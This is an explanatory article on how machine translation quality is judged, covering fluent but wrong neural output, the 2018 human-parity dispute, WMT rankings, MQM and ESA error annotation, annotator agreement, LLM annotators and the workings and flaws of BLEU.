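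The experiment used only one passage of each kind. The disfluent passage had also received fairly low ratings for adequacy, and half the participants who understood every other passage misunderstood this one, so participants may have lost trust because they couldn't follow it. At the start, 57% of the misleading group had a positive opinion of machine translation, compared with 31% of the disfluent group. With only 28 people, an average fall of 0.21 is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.8 to a rise of about 0.4.

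Martindale and Carpuat didn't ask about meaning again after showing the human translation, so some participants may never have noticed that it contradicted the machine translation. Carroll's students did mark down the wrong sentence about automata, perhaps because their task required them to compare it with the reference. Readers can answer a question about trust without comparing the translations, so they can make little use of the correct one even when it is on screen.

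Most people who rely on machine translation never see a correct translation to compare it with. In *Machine Translation Believability*, Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021) define believability as how likely such readers think it is that a translation matches the meaning of the source. They had annotators score neural translations for believability, fluency and adequacy, and found that believability was closely related to fluency but distinct from it. A first look at examples suggested that the difference lay in the meaning of the sentences.

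Readers without the source can catch some absurd translation errors, but very few plausible ones. Suppose a hotel guest's words are translated as "Our luggage speaks Italian." The sentence is grammatical, but the clerk would suspect a mistake. The clerk would have little reason to doubt "We do speak Italian," which is also grammatical and is something a guest is likely to say. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested aids for readers who can't check the source, such as highlighted errors.

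### Why neural systems make more of these errors

Until about 2016, most translation systems were statistical. A typical one cut the source sentence into short phrases, looked up possible translations of each phrase in a table, and used a separate model of the target language to choose among them and put them in order. It had to cover every phrase, so most of the content usually survived, but the joins between phrases were often clumsy, with mistakes like "We not speak Italian."

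A neural system writes its translation one word (or piece of a word) at a time, calculating how probable each possible next word is from the source sentence and the words it has already written. Nothing in this procedure forces it to account for every word of the source. When the source is about an unfamiliar subject or contains rare words, the system gets little useful information from it, and the words already written may largely determine the next one. Because the system has learned from millions of sentences how good text continues, the result can read well even when it has little to do with the source.

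Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, compared statistical and neural systems on texts unlike those they were trained on. The statistical systems' output was mostly adequate but not fluent, while the neural systems' was mostly fluent but not adequate. The test was deliberately difficult, and the systems were much weaker than today's.

In *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues studied systems of varying quality in six language pairs. They used one program to predict whether each translation was grammatical and another to predict whether it matched the meaning of a reference translation. Neural systems consistently produced more fluent but inadequate output than statistical ones. These errors became rarer when a system's overall quality improved, for instance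 through further training on the right kind of text. The counts depend on how well the programs recognised such errors, since people did not check every translation.

Researchers call some of these errors hallucinations, but they draw the line in different places. Müller and colleagues use the word for translations that are fluent but unrelated to the source. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, have a broader definition, which covers text that adds something the source doesn't support (extrinsic hallucination) or contradicts the source (intrinsic hallucination). Three wrong translations of "Non parliamo italiano" show the difference:

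| Translation | Relation to the source | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| "The museum opens at nine" | Unrelated | Under both definitions |
| "We don't speak Italian, but our son does" | Adds a claim | Under the broader one |
| "We do speak Italian" | Contradicts it | Under the broader one |

The sentence about the museum is the least faithful of the three, but it's the one a clerk is most likely to question, because it makes no sense as an answer. The clerk would probably accept the other two. A translation that is unrelated to its source may therefore do less harm than one that gets a single fact wrong.

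### Does text that reads easily seem truer?

People may trust a fluent but wrong translation because they tend to judge a statement truer when it is easier to process, a quality psychologists call processing fluency. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999), people saw statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. They judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance would predict, but not the hard-to-read ones. Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and it has a similar effect. *The Truth About the Truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) combined the results of dozens of experiments and found that people rated repeated statements as moderately truer than new ones.

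None of this work tested translations. The experimenters varied colour or repetition rather than grammar, and mostly used trivia that participants had no strong views about. Processing fluency also doesn't easily explain the trust experiment's result. The human translation that participants read after the misleading passage was presumably at least as easy to read, so ease of reading gave them no reason to prefer the machine's version.

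The effect also seems to depend on what people have learned. In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (Unkelbach, 2007), participants practiced on statements where the easily read ones tended to be false, and then became more likely to judge easily read statements false. If ease of reading is a learned clue, readers of translations may treat good prose as a sign of accuracy because it usually has been one.

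People who trust fluent translations have some evidence for doing so. High fluency came with high adequacy in the DARPA results from 1994, and Martindale and Carpuat report that 434 of the 43,911 segments submitted to WMT in 2016, or about 1%, were misleading. Even if only a quarter of all segments were fluent, about 4% of the fluent ones would be misleading. A reader who trusted fluent text would have been right most of the time, though 4% is a high error rate for a medical leaflet or a police investigation. Fluency becomes a less reliable sign of accuracy if systems improve faster in fluency than in accuracy.

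### The dispute over human parity

Evaluators have more help than ordinary readers, but they can still miss errors if the evaluation's design makes them hard to see. In March 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its system had matched professional translators on Chinese news. The team's paper, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018), defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers compared each English sentence with the Chinese source and scored it with a slider. They scored Microsoft's best system about as high as the professional translation.

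Under this definition, parity is easier to reach with worse judges, because careless or inexpert scoring adds noise that makes a real difference harder to detect.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to choose between the Microsoft system's output and the human translation. The translators saw the Chinese source when judging adequacy, but only the two English versions when judging fluency. For both judgments, some items were single sentences and others were whole documents.

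| Question | Text shown | Preferred machine | No preference | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Single sentence | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy | Whole document | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency | Single sentence | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency | Whole document | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When translators judged single sentences for adequacy, they chose the machine translation more often than the human one, but the difference was not statistically significant. When they judged whole documents for adequacy, they significantly preferred the human translation. For fluency, they significantly preferred the human translation for both sentences and documents. Excluding ties, the share of judgments favoring the human translation rose from 46% for sentences to 58% for documents on adequacy, and from 62% to 69% on fluency.

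The translators found the machine's sentences less fluent than the human ones but did not find them less adequate, so these figures don't fit the idea that smooth machine prose had fooled them. Instead, the judges seem to have missed errors that a reader can see only by comparing one sentence with another. In one article, for example, the system gave the same smartphone app three different names, and a judge who saw each name in a separate sentence could easily accept all three.

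Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found another problem with the test material. Half of the Chinese texts were themselves translations of English articles. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing and keeps traces of its source language, which makes it easier for a machine to translate back into English. Judges ranked the human translations significantly above Microsoft's for texts originally written in Chinese, but there was no significant difference for texts originally written in English.

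Toral and colleagues also compared professional translators with non-experts. The professionals agreed with one another more and distinguished human from machine translations more clearly. Both groups ranked translations on overall quality, so the comparison can't show whether the professionals were better at noticing wrong meanings, bad English or both.

Of the conditions in this dispute, judging sentences in isolation is the one most clearly linked to missing errors of meaning. Läubli and colleagues varied the amount of text judges saw while keeping the same two translations and the same kind of judge. Toral and colleagues had only a few judges, but later comparisons of crowd workers with professionals who mark errors also support the case for expertise.

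The effect of access to the source is harder to establish. Microsoft's crowd workers had the source and still rated the system's translations as highly as the professionals', so access alone is not enough for raters to catch errors. Läubli and colleagues could not measure how much it helps, because whenever they withheld the source, they also asked raters to judge fluency instead of adequacy.

### How human translators rank now

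In 2019 WMT restricted its test sets to texts originally written in the source language and began showing judges sentences in document order. Machine translation has improved a great deal since then, and human translations no longer always score higher, even in a better evaluation.

In some evaluations, WMT ranks the human reference alongside the competing systems, and annotators mark the errors in both. Kim and colleagues compiled the results of the evaluations that used MQM. The reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. That year, it came second of 15 from Japanese into Chinese and eighth of 15 from English into Spanish. English into German had two references, which came sixth and ninth of 19.

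An easier standard is whether the human reference reaches the winning cluster, the group of top entries that the evaluation can't reliably separate. Human references did so in 7 of 11 language pairs in WMT's main evaluation in 2024. In 2025 they did so in only 6 of 15 (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Hidden errors are a less plausible explanation for these results than for Microsoft's 2018 result, because the WMT judges had the source and saw more than isolated sentences.

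A human translation may also rank low because the particular translator did a poor job. In the MQM evaluations that Kim and colleagues compiled, annotators found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference segments, depending on the language pair. The worst case was Chinese into English in 2023, where the reference ranked 12th of 16. Human translators make fluent errors too. Every set of references contained additions that the source didn't support, and wrong names, which don't affect a sentence's grammar, made up nearly 15% of the errors in the references from Hebrew into English.

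The way translations are shown to judges can also change how the human one ranks. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators mark errors in ten English-to-Japanese translations, one of them human, of texts from WMT25 and score each out of 100. When judges saw one translation at a time, the human version came fifth, 4.9 points behind the leader. When they saw several side by side, it came third, 1.9 points behind with three on screen and 1.4 with four.

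The judges marked fewer errors per segment in the side-by-side layouts than when they saw one translation at a time, so seeing the translations together does not seem to have exposed more errors in the machine versions. The systems in third and fourth place had also been within a point of the human translation in the one-at-a-time scores, so a little noise could have changed their order. The experiment shows that a rank can depend on the layout, but the reason is unclear.

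WMT (2026) used this side-by-side method for its 2026 evaluation, and human translators did better. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the results for 16 language pairs from the published scores. Human translation from scratch came first among the 44 entries, whether every segment or every document counted equally. Human post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine's draft, came eighth when segments counted equally, behind six machine systems, and second when documents did. Counting documents equally gives much more weight to spoken material, because judges saw each spoken document as a single segment, while a software document could have dozens.

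Human translators ranked first, but their lead is less certain than the ranking alone would indicate. Human translations were included in only six of the 16 language pairs, and judges scored different systems on different sets of segments, so Kanojia and colleagues treat the ranks as descriptive rather than as the result of a strict contest. Two of the six pairs were English into Estonian and English into Icelandic. Both target languages have relatively little training data, which may give human translators more of an advantage.

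The judges marked about 0.30 major errors per segment in the translations from scratch and 0.36 in the post-edited ones. They didn't record the type of each error, so these figures can't show whether the human translators did better on adequacy or fluency.

An LLM judge ranked the two kinds of human translation in the opposite order. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) prompted GPT-4.1 mini to look for accuracy errors with the source text provided, and for fluency errors and inconsistencies without it. Post-edited translations had an average rank of 1.3 in the language pairs where they appeared, while translations from scratch averaged 13.3.

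The FACET researchers suggest that the model may have favoured polished translations over first drafts, or that it may have penalised human translators for departing from the structure of the source. People gave high scores to translation from scratch, which makes the second explanation more likely, although the two analyses covered different sets of language pairs. If that explanation is right, the model marked translators down for the freedom that often makes a translation read naturally.

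## Does marking errors work better than giving a score?

A rater can give a translation 70 out of 100 without identifying any errors. Anyone who disagrees can't tell whether the rater disliked the grammar, missed a mistranslation or is just strict. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which came out of two European Union projects that ran from 2012 to 2018, annotators must mark the errors, and a formula then turns the marked errors into a score.

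Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, set out the scoring scheme that became standard. An annotator reads the source and the translation with the whole document in view and highlights each faulty stretch of text, called a span. The annotator gives each span a category, such as mistranslation or omission (both under accuracy), grammar or spelling (both under fluency), terminology or style, and then a severity. Major errors are real mistakes of translation or grammar, minor errors are smaller imperfections, and neutral ones are matters of taste. Annotators mark at most five errors in a segment, choosing the worst if there are more. If a segment is too garbled to separate the errors, they mark all of it as a "non-translation".

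| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Non-translation | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral | 0 |

The penalties add up to a score from 0 (perfect) to 25. "We not speak Italian" has a minor grammar error and scores 1. "We do speak Italian" has a major mistranslation and scores 5, so the faithful version ranks better. On the Linguistic Data Consortium's scale, the second sentence could still have received a middling adequacy mark, but MQM gives no credit for its correct words.

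The 1 for the first sentence is less certain. An annotator who applied the definition of a major error strictly could call "We not speak" a real grammatical mistake, and the two candidates would then tie. Annotators in the study were seldom this strict, calling about 5% of grammar errors major in translations into German and 18% in translations into English.

### What the weights decide

The weights depend only on severity, apart from the discount for punctuation and the special penalty for garbled text, so a major grammar error is penalized as heavily as a major mistranslation. Adequacy still counts for more in practice, because annotators rate accuracy errors as major much more often. They rated 24% of accuracy errors and 2% of fluency errors as major in the German translations, and 69% and 10% in the English ones. Fluency errors made up about a third of the errors marked in German but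 only 13% of the machine systems' penalty points, partly because most were punctuation errors.

Marking errors requires someone to decide how many clumsy phrases are as bad as one wrong meaning. If a wrong meaning has a weight of 5, a faithful translation with five small grammar errors ties with one that reverses the message. With a weight of 10, which the general MQM standard recommends, the reversal would count as twice as bad as the five grammar errors. With a weight of 1, the two Italian candidates would tie. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between telling systems apart and keeping their ranking stable when the data were resampled.

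That reason is statistical and has nothing to do with how much an error harms a reader. A hospital that translates dosage instructions could reasonably choose a much higher weight. Many versions of MQM also have a "critical" severity above major. Freitag and colleagues left it out because what counts as critical depends on the context, so in their scheme a reversed medical warning gets the same penalty as any other major error. But anyone who prefers different weights can recalculate the scores from the marked errors, which isn't possible with a single score out of 100.

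### Experts against crowd workers

Freitag and colleagues used the scheme to check WMT's results from 2020. They took ten sets of news translations from English into German, three of them by humans, and ten from Chinese into English, two of them by humans. Six professional translators for each language pair marked the errors, with three translators assigned to each segment, which produced more than 100,000 annotated segments. Another six professionals for each pair and a group of crowd workers gave the same translations a plain score from 0 to 6.

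WMT's own ratings were on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers and translators rated the German translations against the source, and crowd workers rated the English ones against a reference translation, without seeing the Chinese source. The table shows where the human translations ranked under each method.

| Evaluation | English into German | Chinese into English |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's original ratings | 1st, 4th and 10th of 10 | 9th of 9 (only one rated) |
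| Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | 1st, 2nd and 5th of 10 | 2nd and 7th of 10 |
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 1st, 2nd and 3rd of 10 | 1st and 2nd of 10 |
| Professionals, MQM | 1st, 2nd and 3rd of 10 | 1st and 2nd of 10 |

The professionals rated the human translations well ahead of the machine translations on MQM, where lower scores are better. The human translations into German scored between 0.75 and 1.41, against 2.02 for the best machine system, and those into English scored 3.43 and 3.62, against 5.03. For Chinese into English, the systems that WMT's crowd ranked higher tended to rank lower with the professionals.

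The German translation that WMT's raters had ranked last was an existing human translation that linguists had paraphrased as freely as they could. Freitag and colleagues suspect that inexperienced raters prefer literal translations because they are easier to check against the source. Professionals could see that the paraphrase was correct. MQM may also protect such a translation, because annotators have to find an error in it before they can mark it down.

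Still, the professionals who gave only a score from 0 to 6 also ranked every human translation above the machine systems, and their ranking of the machine systems mostly agreed with MQM. So the switch from crowd workers to professionals probably explains more of the new ranking than the switch from scores to marked errors. Freitag and colleagues concluded that plain scores from professionals would be good enough for a campaign like WMT. The two methods agreed much less on individual segments, with a rank correlation of about .5, but different people applied them, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the raters.

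MQM also recorded where the systems went wrong. The machine systems lost 4.3 times as many points to mistranslation as the human translators did in German, and 1.9 times as many in English. The human translators did worse on additions in both languages, and on omissions in English. Freitag and colleagues think the translators may have given up some accuracy for fluency, which would fit the trade-off Lim and colleagues found when comparing translations of the same sentence. Overall, though, the human translators of 2020 were ahead on both accuracy and fluency.

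The new ratings also changed which metrics looked good. Across the machine systems, the metrics' average correlation with the human scores rose from .54 under WMT's ratings to .88 under MQM for German, and from .32 to .55 for English. Nearly all the metrics agreed with the experts better than WMT's human raters did. This makes the metrics better than WMT's raters only if the MQM ratings are right, but the separate group of professionals gave those ratings some support by reaching nearly the same ranking.

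When the human translations were added to the comparison, the metrics' average rank correlation with MQM fell from .64 to .12 for German and from .44 to .16 for English. The experts had clearly ranked the human translations highest, but the metrics generally hadn't.

### Cheaper ways to mark errors

Reliable MQM scores take a lot of expert work. Freitag and colleagues estimated that getting close to their full ranking would take 951 rated segments per system for German and 3,720 for English. Many researchers don't use human evaluation at all. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) found none in 55 of the 82 papers they examined on translation models from the 2025 conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional society.

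*Error Span Annotation* (2024) proposes a simpler procedure, ESA. Annotators mark error spans as major or minor, without choosing categories, and then score the translation from 0 to 100. Finding the errors first is meant to make the score better informed. In the trials, ESA took 32% less time than MQM and didn't need annotators trained in MQM's categories. Annotators also agreed more closely with one another and with their own earlier answers. A score calculated from the marked spans alone did worse than the score annotators chose, so marking errors seems to work better as preparation for scoring than as a replacement for it.

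WMT used ESA for 14 of its 16 language pairs in 2025. ESA saves time, but without error categories, the marks don't show whether a system is weak in adequacy or in fluency. Because annotators choose the score freely, they can also disagree again about how much to penalize a reversed meaning. Two annotators might both mark "do" in "We do speak Italian" as a major error, but one might give the sentence 5 out of 100 and the other 60.

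Zouhar and colleagues tested Contrastive ESA, the side-by-side version of ESA, on ten English-to-Japanese translations, plus two duplicates to check consistency. A segment took an average of 77.8 seconds with one translation on screen and 53.7 seconds with three, or 31% less. The average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 20.0 points to 17.0.

Part of the time saved came from marking fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9. The time per marked error fell by only 13%. Annotators were also no more consistent with themselves. When they scored the same translation twice, their scores differed by 9.7 points with one translation on screen and 10.5 with three. A translation scored very slightly lower when a much better one was next to it. Showing three at a time therefore improves speed and agreement between annotators, but it's unclear whether they catch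 as many errors. This also matters for automatic evaluation, because WMT takes the correct answers for its 2026 test of error-detection systems from contrastive ESA.

### Do two annotators mark the same errors?

If finding errors didn't depend on judgment, two careful annotators would highlight nearly the same text. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, measured how closely annotators agreed using F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the second annotator's marked characters that the first also marked. Recall is the share of the first annotator's marked characters that the second also marked.

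F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the first annotator highlights "do" in "We do speak Italian" (two characters) and the second highlights "do speak" (eight, with the space). Recall is 2/2, precision is 2/8, and F1 is .40. Both annotators have found the same mistake, but F1 is low because they disagree about where it ends. If one also calls it minor and the other major, the shared characters get half credit and F1 drops to .20.

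WMT had two people annotate each translation in 14 language pairs. Lavie and colleagues report that the second person's annotations had an average F1 of 47% against the first person's, although the 14 separate figures they list average 40%. The best automatic system averaged 13%.

Agreement between people ranged from 12% for English into Japanese to 93% for English into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania. In half of the pairs it was below 34%. Agreement was high for Maasai because many of the translations were so bad that annotators marked the entire segment as wrong. When two annotators both did this, they agreed on every character. Something similar happened with Egyptian Arabic, at 78%, because many systems had written in another variety of Arabic. Where translations were mostly good and the errors small, people often marked different things. For Japanese, the best system's 10% was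 nearly as high as the second person's 12%.

F1 also has a flaw when calculated for one translation at a time. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) points out that every annotation with no overlap scores zero. If the first annotator found no errors, a second who marked one stray comma gets the same score as one who marked the whole paragraph.

Agreement on error spans is modest even when two spans count as a match if they share a single character. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) reports an F1 between people of .51 in MQM data from 2023 and .45 in WMT's ESA data from 2025. Almaghout and colleagues also measured agreement on the scores with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Nearly all the values were below .667, the minimum researchers commonly want before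 drawing even tentative conclusions, though Almaghout and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold may be unrealistic for such a subjective task.

Their figures by category suggest that annotators agree more easily on errors of meaning than on errors of style. When annotators had to mark overlapping text and choose the same category, F1 was .37 for mistranslation and .36 for omission, but only .19 for awkward style, .18 for grammar and .14 for spelling. Common categories have an advantage because two annotators are more likely to match on them by chance, but additions were rare and still reached .26. Carroll's raters in 1966 showed the opposite pattern, disagreeing more about whether the meaning had survived than about how clear the English was. They gave one number for a whole sentence, so perhaps people agree more easily on where the meaning went wrong than on how much of it is left.

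MQM and ESA can still be useful for ranking systems when two annotators agree only weakly, because disagreements over single segments can cancel out across thousands of them, unless an annotator has a consistent habit. In Freitag and colleagues' Chinese-to-English data, one professional annotator gave more than three times as many penalty points for fluency as another, though all six had similar workloads. A system's measured balance of adequacy and fluency errors can therefore depend on who marked its translations.

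### Errors that quick annotators miss

Two annotators may mark different text because they disagree about what an error is, or because each overlooks errors that the other catches. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) gave experts as much time as they wanted, to find errors that might otherwise be missed. Thirteen professional linguists annotated English-to-Russian translations of 497 segments from WMT's 2024 evaluation. Each segment had one human translation and seven by top-rated systems. A second group, native Russian speakers with good English but not necessarily translation experience, annotated the same material with ESA.

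| Annotators | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's, using ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| Second group, using ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Experts, using RATE | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The experts marked 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators marked, while WMT's annotators marked only 21% of those the experts marked. The second group used nearly the same procedure as WMT but found five times as many errors, so the choice of annotators and the time they spend seem to matter more than the form they fill in. Some of the additional marks may be matters of opinion. The experts marked only 65% of the errors the second group marked, and without an answer key, there is no way to tell whether the other 35% were false alarms or errors the experts missed.

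The experts' procedure, RATE, has a short list of categories and a severity scale from 1 to 5. It also reintroduces separate scores for accuracy and fluency, each out of 100.

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Dubformer | 83.65 | 84.08 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.39 | 78.80 |
| Human | 80.81 | 87.08 |
| GPT-4 | 78.12 | 74.81 |
| Unbabel | 76.06 | 81.05 |
| Yandex | 73.87 | 82.82 |
| Online-G | 71.48 | 77.26 |
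| Llama 3 70B | 71.36 | 68.98 |

Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may now be more accurate than human translators but still less fluent. If so, the common worry that machine translation is fluent but inaccurate would be out of date for these systems.

The evidence for this is thin. Only two of the seven systems beat the human translation on accuracy, by 2.8 and 1.6 points, and the other five trailed it on both accuracy and fluency. The study covers one language pair and one human translation of each text, so a more careful translator might have matched those two systems on accuracy. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, whose system was among those judged, though it didn't beat the human translation on accuracy or fluency. The finding on fluency is better supported, since all seven systems scored below the human translation, but it also relies on a single human translation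 of each text.

The human translation's rank also depends on how the same expert judgements are combined. It comes first, just ahead of Dubformer, if accuracy and fluency count equally. It comes second if the severities of all the marked errors are added up, and third, behind Dubformer and Claude 3.5, if the marks are converted to MQM's penalties of 5 for a major error and 1 for a minor one. Adding up severities favours fluent translations more than MQM does. The experts marked an average of 3.00 errors of form per segment, with an average severity of 2.74, and 1.56 errors of meaning, with an average severity of 3.89, so form contributes 8.2 points to the total and meaning only 6.1. MQM gives meaning more weight because its penalties for major and minor errors are further apart.

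### Models as annotators

If error marking is reliable because of the time experts spend on it, a language model that could do the same work would remove most of the cost. Almaghout and colleagues gave four models the instructions that human annotators receive, without worked examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best. On WMT's 2025 data, its scores agreed with human scores significantly less than human scores agreed with each other in 20 of 44 combinations of language pair and text type, and significantly more in 8. All four models found minor errors especially hard.

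The worst failure was in Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, and human annotators gave them zero, as the guidelines required. The models had the same instruction but scored these translations highly because the meaning was correct.

Stronger models with better examples do much better. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had three experts mark errors in each of 600 English-to-Russian translations. They compared models with the experts by matching overlapping spans, a looser test than WMT's. One expert's F1 against the others was 45.5%. GPT-5.4, given two carefully chosen examples, reached 48.7%. When GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a report and Claude merged them, the merged reports reached 52.1%. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers compared many designs on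 these same translations. The merged reports found 82% of the serious errors that an expert had marked, while another expert found 65%. Experts were still better at predicting which of two translations would have the better MQM score, at 75% against 69%.

Annotating 10,000 segments this way costs about $1,720, compared with $48,920 for one pass by a professional. In English-to-German and Chinese-to-English MQM data, the merged reports matched people's marks at least as well as a second annotator did. They did slightly worse in WMT's English-to-Italian and English-to-Chinese ESA data, because about 90% of what the models marked had no counterpart in the human annotations. Some of those marks must be false alarms, but others may be errors that the annotators missed, as WMT's annotators missed most of the errors the experts found in Russian.

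## What does BLEU measure, and where did it fail?

BLEU counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with a reference translation, rather than identifying errors. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM introduced it in *BLEU* (2002) as a stand-in for human judges, and the name is short for "bilingual evaluation understudy". They assumed that the closer a machine translation is to a professional human one, the better it is.

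### Counting matches

BLEU starts from precision, the share of the output's words that also appear in a reference. Simple precision is easy to cheat, since an output of "the" repeated seven times would score 7/7 against the reference "The cat is on the mat". Papineni and colleagues therefore limit how often a word can match to the highest number of times it appears in any single reference. "The" appears twice in this reference, so the precision falls to 2/7.

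BLEU counts longer strings in the same way. An n-gram is a run of *n* words, so "speak Italian" is a 2-gram. For each length from 1 to 4, BLEU adds up the clipped matches over the whole test set:

*p*ₙ = clipped matches of length *n* / all n-grams of length *n* in the output

Precision alone would favour very short outputs. "Speak Italian" has perfect precision against the reference "We don't speak Italian". The usual remedy is to measure recall as well, which is the share of the reference that the output covers. But BLEU allows several references with different wordings, and a good translation uses only one of them. Papineni and colleagues chose a brevity penalty instead, where *c* is the total length of the output and *r* that of the closest references:

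BP = 1 if *c* > *r*, and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise

"Speak Italian" is half as long as the reference, so its penalty is e^(1 − 2), or .37. The final score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by the penalty:

BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

The score runs from 0 to 1, though researchers usually multiply it by 100 and call the units points. Because BLEU takes a geometric mean of its precisions, a single precision of zero makes the whole score zero. This rarely happens over hundreds of sentences, but it would happen to both Italian candidates, because neither shares a run of three words with the reference. The table therefore uses a version that counts only single words and pairs.

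| Translation | Words matched | Pairs matched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "We not speak Italian" | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 | .50 |
| B: "We do speak Italian" | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 | .50 |
| "None of us speaks Italian" | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

A and B both score the square root of 3/4 × 1/3, or 0.5, so the clumsy correct translation ties with the fluent reversal. A translation that is both fluent and correct scores zero, because "speaks" doesn't even count as a match for "speak".

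The tie depends on how the program divides the text. Some programs split "don't" into "do" and "n't", which gives B another match and puts it ahead, .64 to .39. If the reference is "We do not speak Italian", the two candidates tie again, at .64. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn note in *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) that such choices can change scores a good deal, which is why researchers now use a standard program called SacreBLEU.

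Longer sentences have the same problem. If a 20-word translation differs from its reference by one word in the middle, its BLEU score over all four n-gram lengths is .86 whichever word it is, so replacing "large" with "big" lowers the score as much as replacing "never" with "always".

Papineni and colleagues nevertheless thought that BLEU captured both adequacy and fluency. They argued that a translation that uses the same words as the references tends to be adequate, and that longer matches account for fluency. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, because a translation with the reference translator's words probably conveys the content, and one with those words in the same order is probably good English. But good English counts towards the longer matches only if it uses the references' phrasing. Papineni and colleagues point out that BLEU heavily penalises the fluent phrase "East Asian economy"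 if every reference has "economy of East Asia".

"BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation" argues that the metric needs to be right only on average over a test set. Every system is scored against the same references, and if several translators with different styles wrote them, errors caused by chance differences in wording should average out. By that standard, it is unfair to judge BLEU on a single four-word Italian sentence.

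"BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation" reports a test on five sets of translations from Chinese, three by commercial systems and two by people. BLEU's scores had a correlation of .99 with the ratings of ten English speakers, who judged only readability and fluency, and .96 with those of ten native Chinese speakers. The commercial systems scored between .05 and .09, while the two people scored .19 and .26. As in Carroll's data, a gap that wide would produce a high correlation by itself. Even the better human translator's score was low, because few translations closely match another person's wording.

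### Thousands of translations with the same score

In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) showed that a translation can often be reordered without lowering its BLEU score. One can cut a sentence between any two neighbouring words that don't form a matching pair, then rearrange the pieces without losing any matches. A sentence of *k* words with *b* matching pairs has *k* − *b* pieces, which can go in (*k* − *b*)! orders. Candidate B has three pieces ("We", "do" and "speak Italian") and therefore six possible orders. One of these, "Speak Italian we do", also scores .50.

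One real output began "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane". It had 18 words and punctuation marks, with 10 adjacent pairs that matched a reference translation. Keeping those pairs together leaves 8 blocks, which can be arranged in 8!, or 40,320, ways without lowering the BLEU score. One of these arrangements starts "which will he was". Some sentences in the same test had more than 10⁷³ such arrangements. Replacing an unmatched word with another unmatched word doesn't lower the score either, so "We zebra speak Italian" also gets .50.

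Callison-Burch and colleagues acknowledge that real systems don't shuffle their output at random and that better translations have fewer places to cut. So they also looked for cases where BLEU had misjudged real systems. In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation run by NIST, the US standards agency, the entry that people ranked first of seven came sixth by BLEU. English speakers had produced that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six were all statistical systems trained on the same texts, and developers had tuned most of them to score well on BLEU.

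One test sentence reported that an Iranian official would boycott a conference. The system that BLEU ranked second lost this fact, and two judges gave its translation 3 and 2 out of 5 for adequacy. The edited entry said the official would not attend and got 5 and 4. Both versions had roughly the same number of matches with the reference translations, partly because "will not attend" doesn't match "would boycott".

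BLEU predicted adequacy and fluency scores well for six similar systems but poorly for the edited entry, which worked differently. It accounted for only 14% of the variation in adequacy scores across all seven entries (an R² of .14), but 87% without the edited entry. For fluency, removing that entry raised the figure from almost nothing to 74%.

Callison-Burch and colleagues found the same problem with Systran, a commercial system built on hand-written rules that had beaten IBM's Candide on adequacy in the DARPA evaluations. They compared it with a statistical system trained on so little text that its BLEU score was only slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges rated each system's translations of 300 French sentences, and gave Systran much higher marks for both adequacy and fluency. BLEU's errors didn't cancel out here because they mostly lowered the scores of one kind of system.

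### How a bad system makes a metric look good

Despite these faults, BLEU correlated highly with human judgement at WMT. Mathur and colleagues traced this partly to outliers, systems much worse or better than the rest. Any metric can score a terrible system low, and the usual correlation coefficient weights extreme points heavily, so one such system can produce a high correlation even if the metric ranks the others badly.

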